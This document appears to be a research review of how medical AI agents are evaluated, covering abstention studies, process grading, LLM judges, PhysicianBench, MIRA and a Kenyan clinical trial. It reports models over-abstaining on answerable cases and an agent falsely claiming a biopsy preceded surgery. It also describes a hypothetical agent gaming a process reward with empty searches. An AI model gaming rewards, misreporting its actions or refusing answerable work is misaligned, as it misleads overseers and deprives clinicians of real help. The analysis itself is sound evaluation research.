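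The consequences are clearer in psychiatry, where doctors often have no laboratory test to confirm a diagnosis. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (Presacan, Grama and colleagues, 2026) used 1,048 case notes from a psychiatric hospital in Romania. Two psychiatrists judged whether each note contained enough information for a diagnosis, and a third resolved disagreements. The researchers then gave models the notes and told them to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient.

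Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes were insufficient, and Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral 3.1 24B diagnosed fewer of them, but it also refused to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. If 90 of every 1,000 notes are insufficient, as in this study, it would defer unnecessarily on over 500 of every 1,000, which would make it of little use to a clinic.

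A correct deferral is hard to define because the two psychiatrists did not always agree on when the evidence was insufficient. Both judged it insufficient in 9% of cases and they disagreed in about 10%, so when one judged a note insufficient, the other agreed only about half the time. Because so few notes were judged insufficient, the over-commitment rates are less certain than the over-abstention rates.

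Presacan and colleagues also revealed the notes one section at a time, so that a model could ask for more information. Unprompted, GPT-5.4 asked at the first stage in only about a quarter of the cases that needed it, and Claude Opus 4.6 in more than half. Diagnoses made before the psychiatrists considered the evidence sufficient were less accurate than those made on time. Prompting the models to clarify or abstain reduced early diagnoses but increased missed diagnoses.

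Providing an option to abstain doesn't ensure that a model uses it on the right questions. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the older model Qwen3-14B abstained on 27.9% of medical questions with information missing and on 22.2% of the intact ones. The option reduced its accuracy on the intact questions from 47.8% to 37.2%. Adding worked examples to the prompt made it more selective, reducing abstention on intact questions to 1.3%, but it then abstained on only 9.8% of the questions with information missing. *CLEAR* (2026) found that how often models abstained depended on how the option was phrased, and that larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family were no more robust to changes in phrasing than smaller ones.

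Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, distinguish two kinds of abstention: asking for more evidence and deferring to a clinician. They revealed a quarter, half, three-quarters and all of the evidence for each of 50 synthetic patients, giving 200 situations. When it could only diagnose or abstain, Qwen 3.8 27B made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones, and abstained 63 times. They then let it diagnose, ask for one more piece of evidence or defer.

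With the new options, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but lost 43 of its 105 correct ones. It also correctly diagnosed 15 patients for whom it had previously abstained. The published totals imply that 13 of the 14 avoided errors became deferrals and one became a correct diagnosis. They also imply at least 12 new wrong diagnoses, so the number of errors barely changed.

Qwen also often failed to recognise when it had all the evidence, asking for more in half of the situations where nothing remained to reveal. When more evidence was available, it gave a diagnosis more often after choosing the item itself than after receiving a random one (67.6% against 57.1%), but its diagnoses were no more accurate. The difference in diagnosis rate could be due to chance, and the synthetic cases have no reference label for when deferral is right. Still, the result raises the concern that an agent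 may treat having asked a question as a reason to answer.

Other researchers have tried to improve the signal that triggers a deferral. *KnowGuard* (2025) looks for gaps by comparing the patient's information with outside medical evidence, because a model's own assessment may miss what it doesn't know. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) uses a second model to question the first and adjust its confidence. This reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 40% on average on questions about medical images. Neither method has been shown to work for agents that search a hospital record.

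*From Answers to Arguments* (2026) trained a model in stages to justify its diagnoses and label its confidence low, medium or high. In a test on 50 cases with five runs each, wrong answers with high confidence made up 3.1% of all answers, compared with 17.4% for a model trained in a single stage. High-confidence answers were right 82.2% of the time. Combined with the 3.1% figure, this implies that only about one answer in six had high confidence. If a hospital accepted those answers and sent the rest to a clinician, the clinician would still review about five cases in six, and nearly one in five accepted answers would be wrong.

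## Can the process measures themselves be trusted?

Every process score comes from a program, a person or a language model, and any of them can misjudge a run. When developers use the score to choose or train agents, an agent can also gain by raising its score without investigating any better.

### Four ways to grade an investigation

In the invented pancreatitis case, agent A read the lipase result and an ultrasound report. Agent D was equally careful but read a CT report instead of the ultrasound. The grading method determines whether D gets full marks.

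| Method | What it can verify | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule on logged calls | Whether the agent made a specified call | Fails acceptable alternatives and passes empty calls |
| Match to a reference sequence | Whether the agent followed one known route | Fails every other good route |
| Checkpoints | Whether a required finding, order or statement exists at a given stage | Fails sound plans that the checkpoint's writer did not foresee |
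| Language model as judge | Whether an unfamiliar route or a free-text argument is reasonable | Makes errors that are hard to predict, often in the agent's favour |

A fixed rule such as "request lipase before answering" takes no judgement to apply and gives the same result every time. But a rule that also required an ultrasound would fail agent D, so whoever writes the rule must anticipate every acceptable alternative. KlinikeBench's check for required tools is a fixed rule.

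Scoring an agent against a reference sequence of calls is stricter still. If the reference is lipase followed by ultrasound, agent D matches only one of the two calls. Du, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?*, prepared reference calls for their benchmark, PhysAssistBench, but chose not to score agents on matching them. The benchmark has 324 sessions built from MIMIC-IV records, and each session contains four requests from a physician. A language model grades the agent's answers against a list of criteria, so an agent that makes different calls can still get full marks.

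The judge in PhysAssistBench receives the answer, the true values from the record and the criteria, but not the log. Du and colleagues argue that an answer with the right values must have come from the right calls. This is reasonable for a potassium level of 3.1, which an agent is unlikely to guess, but less convincing for a general recommendation, which an agent could make from medical knowledge alone. They do apply one fixed rule, that every turn must end with a call to a tool named `prepare_to_answer`. The call has no clinical purpose, but an agent that omits it loses marks however good its answer is.

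### Checkpoints in PhysicianBench

*PhysicianBench* combines several of these methods. Its 100 tasks come from written consultations at Stanford, in which a primary care doctor asked a specialist for advice. The agent reads the patient's record, places orders and writes a plan. The benchmark divides the tasks into 670 checkpoints covering data retrieval, clinical reasoning, action and documentation.

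To check an order, a program searches the record system for a new entry with the right drug, dose range and frequency. To check a calculation such as a stroke risk score, a program computes the correct value from the patient's coded data, a language model finds the agent's value in the agent's note, and the program compares the two. A language model grades reasoning and documentation as pass, partial or fail against detailed criteria.

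The program can reliably check whether an order exists, but the accuracy of its check on a risk score depends on the quality of the coded data. An agent that found the patient's high blood pressure in a free-text note could calculate the right score and still fail the check because the program had used a list of diagnoses that omitted that diagnosis.

GPT-5.5, the best of the 12 models tested in spring 2026, completed 46.3% of tasks. As in KlinikeBench, missing one checkpoint fails the whole task, so a model could get this score while passing about 89% of the checkpoints. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rarely reached outright wrong conclusions. When they failed a reasoning checkpoint, it was usually because they left out a required element, such as a dose or a monitoring plan.

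Some of those omissions matter, but others may reflect one specialist's preferences, because each answer key comes from the specialist who handled the original consultation. Eleven clinicians reviewed the tasks to confirm that the checkpoints matched that specialist's answer and were clinically sound, but they were not asked to write their own answers. A different but equally safe plan could therefore fail.

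One published run also shows how a single mistake can count several times. The patient was a 69-year-old woman whose adrenal glands made too little cortisol because steroid eye drops and opioids had suppressed her pituitary gland's hormonal signal to them. Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that the adrenal glands themselves were diseased and recommended fludrocortisone, which she did not need and which can raise blood pressure. It also wrote that she needed an urgent cardiology referral but never placed the order.

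*PhysicianBench* uses this run to illustrate failures in all four categories. But the documentation failure repeats the misdiagnosis, and the retrieval failure is partly a writing failure, because the agent retrieved the diagnosis code but left it out of its output. A doctor would probably describe the run as one wrong diagnosis and one missing referral.

Repeated counting also makes the breakdown of failures by category harder to interpret. Documentation accounts for 28.1% of GPT-5.5's failed checkpoints and only 13.4% of Grok-4.20's, which the paper attributes to strong models attempting fuller notes. A simpler explanation is that a model with fewer reasoning errors will have a higher share of documentation errors even if its notes are no worse.

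### How well do language models grade individual steps?

*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of step grading in this report, but its 1,000 agent runs come from outside medicine, on tasks such as web research and customer service. People with computer science degrees labelled all 8,509 steps as correct (+1), neutral or exploratory (0), or wrong (−1). After a wrong step, every later step that depends on it also counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake. Two people labelled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of steps (Cohen's kappa 0.767).

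They then asked 20 language models, acting as judges, to label the same steps. Step accuracy is the share of a judge's labels that match the human ones. First-error accuracy is the share of runs in which the judge picks the same first wrong step as the humans, or agrees with them that there is none.

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, thinking | 81.6% | 65.8% |
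| Kimi K2.5, thinking | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The published averages imply that roughly 60% of the steps were correct, so a judge that approved every step would score about 60%. Qwen3-4B scored lower. The best judge scored much higher, but it still missed or misplaced the first error in about a third of runs. In a medical audit that is the more serious weakness, because the first error is often the one a clinician needs to find.

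People do not agree perfectly on these labels either. The annotators could see suggestions from three language models, which might have made them agree more often. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without suggestions, they matched the original labels on 84.06% of steps. The best judge's 81.6% is close to that, although the two figures cover different sets of runs. Newer models may judge better than the ones tested, and agents' medical mistakes may be harder to spot than a failed web search.

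Fan and colleagues examined the strongest closed and strongest open judge models in detail and found that both labelled too many steps as correct. The judges had the most trouble with neutral steps, often because the value of a search becomes clear only later. A medical agent takes a neutral step when it opens an old scan report and finds nothing relevant. Approving that step may be harmless, but a judge that counts it as progress will overrate an agent that opens many irrelevant reports.

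Averaging step labels can be misleading even when every label is correct. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents whose runs the study used, but a relatively high share of its steps were correct. It tended to stop early on difficult tasks, before it could make many more mistakes. A medical agent that gave up after two sensible requests could also have a high share of correct steps.

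### Agreement with people in medical benchmarks

Du and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.4-mini, against human raters on 3,864 criteria, and the two agreed on 95.37%. All the answers came from one model, GLM-5, which met about 70% of criteria on average. At that rate, chance alone would produce about 58% agreement, which puts Cohen's kappa at roughly 0.89. This is high, but the raters were AI and language researchers, not clinicians, so the agreement shows that the judge applied the written criteria much as a careful non-specialist would.

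Small grading error rates add up over a long session. The sample averages about 18 criteria per session. If the judge misgrades 4.6% of them independently, it will grade every criterion correctly in only 43% of sessions (0.954^18). Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average score, but they matter more for a measure that requires the agent to pass all four turns.

*ClinDEF* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses five language models to judge whole consultations with simulated patients. Each model scores seven aspects of diagnostic quality, such as the completeness of the history and the reasons for ordering tests. For each aspect, *ClinDEF* drops the highest and lowest scores and averages the other three, so scores of 4, 6, 6, 7 and 10 give 6.3. This limits the effect of one model's unusual scores but does not correct a bias that most of the models share.

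To validate the judges, two licensed physicians and a doctoral student trained in clinical diagnosis reviewed 450 cases using the same instructions. Agreement between the reviewers and the judges can show that people and models apply the instructions similarly, but not that the seven aspects or their weights are right.

Another problem appears in the published scores from Tang and colleagues, who tested 15 models, all now old. The combined quality score ranks the models in exactly the same order as diagnostic accuracy. Part of this match is built in, because a correct diagnosis earns up to 30 of the 100 quality points. Accuracy varies by about 25 percentage points across the models. If the marks for correctness rise in step with accuracy, they account for about 7 of the 17 points between the best and worst quality scores. Good investigation may also lead to correct diagnoses, and the judges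 may rate a consultation more generously when it ends in a correct diagnosis.

The separate scores are more informative than the total. Qwen2.5-7B was the least accurate model but scored highest for completeness of the history, with only 3.8 out of 10. No model scored above 4 out of 10 for acknowledging uncertainty. Evaluators who want to learn about the process should therefore report these scores separately and leave correctness out of the total.

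### Why a log is firmer evidence than an explanation

The missing cardiology referral is what *PhysicianBench* calls an output gap, where the agent writes the correct action in its note but never carries it out. This was the main type of action failure for both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. A judge who read only the notes would credit these orders, but a program that searched the record system would not find them.

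The harness records each call as it happens, and the agent normally can't alter that record. The model writes its explanation separately, and that explanation can be plausible without matching what happened. For example, one WARD agent operated before seeing the biopsy result and then stated that the biopsy had come first, but the order of events in the log contradicted this.

Some of an agent's written claims are easy to check against the patient's record. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that one patient was not taking a drug to reduce stomach acid, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. Claims about the agent's own reasons are much harder to check, because the log can't show whether a report affected the agent's reasoning.

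The PhysicianBench harness cuts off any tool result after 10,000 characters and prompts the agent to narrow its search. A log that records only the request for laboratory results therefore doesn't prove that the decisive value reached the model. Evaluators need a record of the text the model received.

### A search for nothing

Gaming means raising a score by exploiting the way the grader calculates it, without doing the work that the score is supposed to measure. Suppose a developer notices that strong agents send a larger share of their calls to candidate tools, which search the list of valid diagnoses. The developer decides to reward that share directly:

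reward = F1 + 0.5 × (candidate calls/all calls).

An agent has made 20 calls, two of them to candidate tools, and its list of diagnoses would score an F1 of 0.50. Its reward would be 0.50 + 0.05, or 0.55. It has time for one more call before it answers.

| Last call | Candidate share | F1 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2/20 = 10.0% | 0.50 | 0.550 |
| Search the list for a meaningless word | 3/21 = 14.3% | 0.50 | 0.571 |
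| Read a scan report that changes nothing | 2/21 = 9.5% | 0.50 | 0.548 |
| Read a scan report that corrects one diagnosis | 2/21 = 9.5% | 0.60 | 0.648 |

The table assumes a patient with 12 recorded diagnoses and an agent that lists eight, five of them correct. Replacing one wrong diagnosis with a right one then adds 2/20, or 0.10, to F1. The empty search earns 0.024 more than reading a report that changes nothing, so reading a report is the better choice only if it has more than about a 24% chance of correcting a diagnosis. Many reports that a careful doctor would read have a lower chance, so an agent trained on this reward learns to skip them.

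A fixed rule that requires a candidate search would pass an agent whose search returned nothing. A language model judging the log might detect the empty result, but such judges often label neutral steps like this one correct. A measure of contribution, the share of the final diagnoses that came from a search, would give the empty search no credit.

### When the score decides which behaviour survives

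A score that is only reported in a paper has little influence on an agent's behavior, but that influence grows when developers use the score to choose between answers, decide which lessons the agent stores, or adjust the model's weights.

Fan and colleagues tested the mildest of these uses. For each question from GAIA, a set of web research tasks, they gave a judge eight runs and asked it to pick one. The judge could pick the first run it expected to be correct, pick the run with the most good steps, or combine the two judgements. The table shows how often the chosen run was correct.

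| Judge | Expected result only | Most good steps | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, instruct | 37.7% | 41.5% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, thinking | 35.9% | 45.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 37.7% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 56.6% | 50.9% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6% | 49.1% | 58.5% |

For the three stronger judges, choosing by the number of good steps gave worse answers than choosing by the expected result. One likely reason is that longer runs have more steps to count. Combining the two criteria helped every judge. The percentages are consistent with a set of 53 questions, so most of these differences amount to a few questions, and some may be due to chance.

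*EGSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a medical system, uses process scores to decide which lessons an agent keeps. The agent answers questions about chest X-rays using image analysis tools. It attempts each training case up to eight times, stopping once it has two correct and two incorrect runs. The underlying model then gives every step one score for reasoning and one for tool use, each between −1 and 1. EGSE keeps practices that appear in both correct runs and scored above zero in each, unless they conflict with lessons from the failed runs. It turns these practices into written workflows for later cases.

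The step scores determine which workflows the agent reuses, though this isn't training in the usual sense because the model's weights don't change. The workflows raised accuracy on 499 test cases from 73.75% to 77.70%. When Li and colleagues left out the step scores, accuracy was 74.1%, which suggests that the scores produced most of the gain. That 3.6-point difference is about 18 cases, so its size is uncertain.

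EGSE also tests each workflow before storing it. Using the workflow, the agent must answer the current case correctly three times, and do the same for a recent case of the same type if there is one. Without this test, accuracy fell to 73.6%, about the same as with no workflows. In this system, process scores improved diagnosis only when combined with a check on the final answer.

Li and colleagues also report that the average tool-use score rose from 0.14 to 0.31. This is weaker evidence than the gain in accuracy, because EGSE used the same scoring method to select the workflows. The grader also has access to the correct answer, so it may give a high score to a step that pointed toward that answer by luck. The agent also made only 2.3 tool calls per case instead of 5.8, so the average could have risen simply because it dropped its least useful calls. That would be a real gain in efficiency,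 but it would not make the remaining calls any better.

Training a model's weights on such scores would probably increase the risk. EGSE's habits are written down, so a reviewer can read a bad one and delete it, whereas a habit trained into the weights can be detected only from the agent's behavior.

Fan and colleagues showed that a process score can rise when an agent gives up early, and that choosing runs by counting good steps can produce worse answers. These results are not examples of gaming, because neither agent had learned to exploit the score. In medicine, KlinikeBench has a loophole because it gives credit for calls that return no useful result, but the models' low scores for required tools suggest that they were not exploiting it. The empty search above is a prediction about what an agent would learn from a badly designed reward.

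Researchers could test for gaming in a medical agent by training two copies of a model on the same cases, one with the process reward and one without. If the rewarded copy's process score rose but its diagnoses and clinicians' blind ratings of its investigations did not improve, gaming would be the likely explanation.

### Defences and their limits

The simplest defence is to hide the scoring criteria from the agent, as CliniCARE-Bench and KlinikeBench do, so that it can't read them and act to match. This works better for evaluation than for training, because an agent that receives a score after each of thousands of runs can learn what raises it without seeing the criteria. Hidden criteria can also be unfair, since a careful agent may fail a standard it wasn't told about.

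Using several measures makes gaming harder. In the invented example, a developer could track F1, the number of relevant findings the agent retrieved and the share of diagnoses that came from a search. The empty search would improve none of them. But the measures have to fail in different ways. If one language model produces five scores, confident writing may raise them all. Adding the scores into one total also lets an agent make up for a poor investigation with a well-written report.

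Changing the evidence is the most direct way to find out whether a step mattered. An evaluator could replace the pancreatitis patient's high lipase result with a normal one and run agent A again. If it still answers "acute pancreatitis" and cites the lipase result, its explanation is false. If it instead cites a CT report that shows an inflamed pancreas, it may be reasoning well, because doctors can diagnose pancreatitis from a scan. The rest of the record must also match the new result. If a note still describes a high lipase, the agent may react to the contradiction.

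The same method works on tools. Removing the candidate search from the agent that searched for a meaningless word would leave its F1 unchanged, showing that the search contributed nothing. These tests require extra runs, and each version of a case needs several because agents vary from run to run.

Clinicians can catch problems that nobody anticipated, but they can read only a sample of runs. If 2% of runs contain a serious shortcut, a random sample of 50 will miss all of them 36% of the time, and a sample of 150 will miss them 5% of the time. PhysicianBench's reviewers needed about 20 minutes per task, and at that rate 150 runs would take 50 hours. Choosing runs with suspicious features, such as searches that return nothing, would find known problems faster, but part of the sample should stay random to catch shortcuts no one is looking for.

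## How far do benchmark results carry over to patient care?

MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action) is an agent that handles a simulated emergency visit from the first question to hospital admission. In *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Kather and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, MIRA correctly diagnosed 88.9% of 574 patients and beat two groups of physicians on a subset of them. All the patients came from MIMIC-IV. Pharmaphorum's *AI agents can beat doctors in clinical decision-making* reports that MIRA's developers consider it too early for real-world use.

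### A simulated emergency visit

MIRA runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and has eleven tools. Six return findings: the physical examination, blood tests, urine tests, microbiology, imaging and, for pancreatic cancer cases only, documents from earlier visits. Two are for searching a catalogue of procedures and ordering from it. The other three prescribe medication, write a plan and admit the patient with a diagnosis. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* counts more than 85,000 options across these tools, but 85,257 of them are entries in the procedure catalogue, so the figure is a poor measure of how hard the diagnosis is.

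A second language model plays the patient, using the history and home medications in the record. The cases cover appendicitis (148), cholecystitis (129), pulmonary embolism (90), diverticulitis (54), pancreatitis (52), urinary tract infection (49), pneumonia (29) and pancreatic cancer (23).

Kather and colleagues checked 933 conversations and found none in which the simulated patient gave away the diagnosis. The patient also gave consistent answers to 99.4% of rephrased questions. This consistency makes the test reproducible, but real patients forget things and contradict themselves. One referee objected that the simulated patient recounts its history perfectly because its story comes from a discharge summary that a doctor wrote afterwards. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that text written in hindsight makes the diagnosis easier.

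MIRA was less accurate when the patient was more difficult. Its accuracy on 80 cases was 94%, but this fell to 86% when the patient insisted on being healthy and to 84% when the patient claimed to be a different sex from the one recorded. All six changes of this kind lowered accuracy, though none of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

### MIRA against ten physicians

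Two groups of physicians worked through 311 of the cases. The first had four residents and two specialists. After referees called this group unrepresentative, Kather and colleagues added a second group of four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience. MIRA was right in 87.8% of these cases. The published case-by-case comparisons imply that the board-certified physicians were right in about 78% and the first group in about 72%.

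| | Board-certified physician right | Board-certified physician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MIRA right | 225 | 48 |
| MIRA wrong | 18 | 20 |

A ten-point gap over 311 cases is unlikely to be due to chance. But the board-certified group had only four doctors, so one weak performer could have noticeably lowered its average. The difference from this group was not significant for any single disease after correction.

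The physicians didn't work under normal conditions. They questioned the same simulated patient as MIRA and got their findings from the same record, so they could not see the patient or press on a painful abdomen. One referee wrote that the task suited an AI agent better than a human. Another asked for a survey of how realistic the physicians had found it, but Kather and colleagues decided it was too late to get reliable answers.

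The treatment results suggest that the setting affected the physicians. Across 495 comparisons with clinical guidelines, MIRA's orders followed the recommendation in 81%, while the board-certified physicians' orders did so in 50%. The table shows five of the 16 recommendations.

| Recommended treatment | Board-certified physicians | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Pain relief for appendicitis | 24% | 92% |
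| Antibiotic for urinary tract infection | 22% | 78% |
| Intravenous fluid for pancreatitis | 53% | 97% |
| Anticoagulant for pulmonary embolism | 87% | 97% |
| Antibiotic for cholecystitis | 82% | 71% |

Experienced doctors are unlikely to leave three in four appendicitis patients without pain relief. They probably skipped orders that a nurse or a colleague on the ward would normally handle. Kather and colleagues give a similar explanation for why MIRA documented 95% of patients' home medications and the board-certified physicians only 12.5%. They warn against reading that gap as clinical superiority, and the same caution seems right for the guideline scores. The differences were not significant on the last two rows of the table, where an omission could be especially dangerous.

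The diagnostic comparison is probably fairer, since both MIRA and the physicians had to name a diagnosis. But it shows only that MIRA did better than these physicians in MIRA's own working environment, not that it would do better than physicians in an emergency department.

### How safe were its orders?

A board-certified physician checked 468 of MIRA's medication orders for 56 patients and found a wrong dose value in 11 and a wrong route in 15. In one case from the safety review, MIRA prescribed the same anti-nausea drug twice. In another, it correctly started two anticoagulants together but didn't write down when to stop the first.

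After a referee called 56 patients too few, Kather and colleagues extended the safety review to the full cohort of 574. They considered MIRA safe on the measures they assessed, such as drug interactions and doses for patients with poor kidney function. But the sample is still small for detecting rare harms. If a review of this size finds no case of a particular serious error, the true rate could be as high as about one in 190.

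All 574 patients in the main test had been admitted to hospital, so it could not show whether MIRA would send the right people home. Kather and colleagues tested this on 80 constructed variants of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism cases. MIRA admitted all 38 patients who needed admission and 9 of the 42 who did not. Unnecessary admissions are better than missed ones, but they would strain a crowded hospital.

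### What eight diagnoses do to the score

MIRA writes its diagnosis freely and never sees the list of eight well-known diseases, so it can't pick the nearest option as an agent can in *MIMIC-Note-Extract*. The narrow set of cases still makes it look better than it is. Every patient has one of the eight diseases, and none has harmless stomach pain or some other condition. A false alarm can therefore occur only when MIRA mistakes one of the eight for something else.

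Suppose a system recognises 95% of appendicitis cases and wrongly diagnoses appendicitis in 10% of other patients. In MIRA's set, where 26% of patients have appendicitis, 77% of its appendicitis diagnoses would be correct. In an emergency department where 5% of patients with abdominal pain have appendicitis, only 33% would be correct. A surgeon could therefore rely on these diagnoses much less in the emergency department, even though the system's error rates are the same in both settings.

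The selection of cases also removed some of the hardest patients. Kather and colleagues required the emergency department's diagnosis to agree with the one at discharge. This excluded patients whose doctors started with the wrong diagnosis, and these patients would benefit most from a second opinion. The researchers then reviewed 600 cases by hand and dropped 26 with essential evidence missing, which is reasonable because an agent can't be graded fairly on a pneumonia case if the X-ray is at another hospital.

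### What an old record can't answer

MIRA can request any test, but if the patient never had it, the software returns "N/A". In the paper's example of a pneumonia patient, MIRA requested many blood tests and got no value for three of them, including D-dimer, a marker that helps rule out blood clots.

Kather and colleagues defend this rule against SDBench's alternative of having a model invent a plausible result. They point out that an invented result would have to fit all the patient's diseases and drugs, and would be hard to check. They compare "N/A" to a laboratory machine that is out of order. The comparison only partly works because, unlike a broken machine, a missing result in an old record can tell the model something about the patient, since it suggests that the doctors saw no need for the test.

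The rule can also penalise an agent for making a better diagnosis than the original doctors. If a patient has pneumonia and a pulmonary embolism that the hospital missed, an agent that suspects the embolism and requests the right scan gets "N/A". If it names the embolism anyway, the grader marks it wrong, since the recorded diagnosis is pneumonia. Requiring the first and last diagnoses to agree doesn't solve this, because doctors who settle on the wrong disease early may never revise it.

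MIRA receives only the earliest recorded result for each test. This prevents it from using later results of the same test, but it also means MIRA can't repeat a test to see whether the patient is getting worse. If a patient's first scan took place on the third day, this rule alone would not exclude it from the simulated emergency visit.

Finally, the simulated patients never respond to treatment. One patient had diabetes and a dangerously high potassium level of 7.0. MIRA ordered insulin with sugar, a standard way to lower potassium. On a ward, someone would then have to watch for a sharp drop in blood sugar and check the potassium again. In the simulation neither value changes, so the test doesn't cover the period after treatment, when much of the risk begins.

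### One hospital behind many benchmarks

AgentEHR, CliniCARE-Bench, PhysAssistBench and MIRA's test all use patients from the same Boston hospital. *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* adapts MIRA's simulation and also uses cases from that hospital's MIMIC-IV records, but adds a second source, VivaBench. Similar results from these projects are weaker evidence than similar results from several hospitals would be, because an agent may depend on one hospital's habits, such as which blood tests it runs on everyone or how its radiologists phrase a report. One referee noted that very few American centres perform a major pancreatic cancer operation as often as it appears in these records.

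GPT-4o may also have been trained on some of the data. The records date from 2008 to 2019, researchers can obtain them, and OpenAI doesn't disclose what it trains on. At a referee's request, Kather and colleagues acknowledged that they can't rule this out. If the training data did include these records, MIRA's score would be an upper bound. Even if the model didn't memorise individual patients, familiarity with the style of the notes could have helped it, and the physicians in the comparison had no such advantage.

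The referee had also suggested testing several thousand more cases, including some from outside MIMIC-IV. Kather and colleagues declined, saying their sample was already larger than those in related work. More cases from the same database would only make the estimate more precise. A few hundred private records from another hospital, all more recent than the model's training data, would better test whether the result transfers.

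### What should a benchmark add?

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want benchmarks for medical agents to assess clinical reasoning, the safety of the process and the agent's use of resources, as well as the final output. Two of the four authors also worked on MIRA, whose evaluation covers the first three to some degree. Its assessment of resource use shows how much old records limit the proposal.

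To penalise unnecessary requests, Kather and colleagues used a measure based on the Tversky index. In general form, the distance between an agent's requests and the record is

*D* = 1 − *M*/(*M* + *αE* + *βO*),

where *M* is the number of requests that match the record, *E* the number of extra requests and *O* the number of recorded items that the agent omitted. For procedures, they made *α* twice as large as *β*, so an extra request costs more than an omission. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.5, an agent that orders three of five recorded items and one extra has a distance of 1 − 3/(3 + 1 + 1), or 0.40. A second extra request raises it to 0.50.

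The penalty for "extra" tests is flawed because it applies to any test the original doctors did not order. A wasteful scan is penalised as much as one that would have found a missed cancer. Kather and colleagues accept that the recorded work-up is only one of several valid ones. The range of acceptable practice that Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues propose would be a better reference, because clinicians could include useful tests that the patient never had.

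MIRA requested about half of the blood values in the record, compared with roughly 28% to 35% for the physicians, but it also requested more blood tests that were not in the record. Its rate of extra scans was lower than that of the board-certified physicians in 130 of the 311 cases and higher in 22, but it more often left out a scan that the patient had received. A single count of tests would have been misleading, because an extra blood value usually does far less harm than an extra CT scan.

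### Evidence from patients in Kenya

The largest trial covered here took place at Penda Health, a private network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its clinical officers, who treat patients after earning a three-year diploma, used a program called AI Consult, in which GPT-4o read what the officer typed during the visit and gave advice on diagnosis and treatment.

AI Consult worked from the officer's notes and was not a tool-using agent. The trial report does not describe it searching the record or choosing tools. The trial is therefore evidence about language-model advice in general, and only indirect evidence about systems like MIRA.

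An earlier study at Penda, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), found that clinicians with the program made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, which took part in the research, reports that the study covered 39,849 visits across 15 clinics.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group.

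After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with AI Consult, probably because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At one clinic, 329 of 353 patients were in the AI group, and at another only 90 of 675. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely but does not rule out a small one, of perhaps five fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

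The written notes clearly improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, experts were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had AI Consult (adjusted odds ratios of 1.74 and 1.71). The trial did not demonstrate that patients' health also improved, which is a reason for caution in using process scores as a substitute for patient outcomes. However, the trial may have been too small to detect an improvement. Agweyu and colleagues cite a calculation that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

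A 14-day measure would also miss some benefits. Michigan Public (2026) describes an officer who heard an unusual heart sound in an infant and credits the program with making sure she acted on it. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect. If she had sent the child home, the harm might not have appeared until months later. One case isn't enough to show how often this happens.

In a trial with members of the public, people who asked AI about medical symptoms also made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search (Reuters, *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*, 2026). The trial did not test clinicians, who might notice bad advice more easily.

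### Do clinicians accept wrong advice?

Developers of medical agents usually rely on a clinician to prevent harm. Kather and colleagues suggest that every order from MIRA could wait until a physician approves it, and EKFZ for Digital Health, Kather's institute in Dresden, quotes him comparing agents to an aeroplane's autopilot. A clinician in this role may be subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

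In the Penda trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had raised its most serious alert. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 91.8% of cases and as somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4.2%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases.

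Too little trust was a bigger problem here than too much. The experts rated 716 responses as unjustified. In at least 439 of these, an officer followed sound advice only partly or not at all, even if the 716 include all 195 cases of full compliance and all 82 cases with neutral or bad advice. Officers acted on unsafe or inappropriate advice in at most 42 of the 1,000 cases.

These numbers are not enough to answer the question for agents. They cover only cases with a serious alert, and an officer may also be misled when the program gives no alert about a real error. Advice that is usually right may make people less careful over time, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that long reliance on it could erode clinicians' skills.

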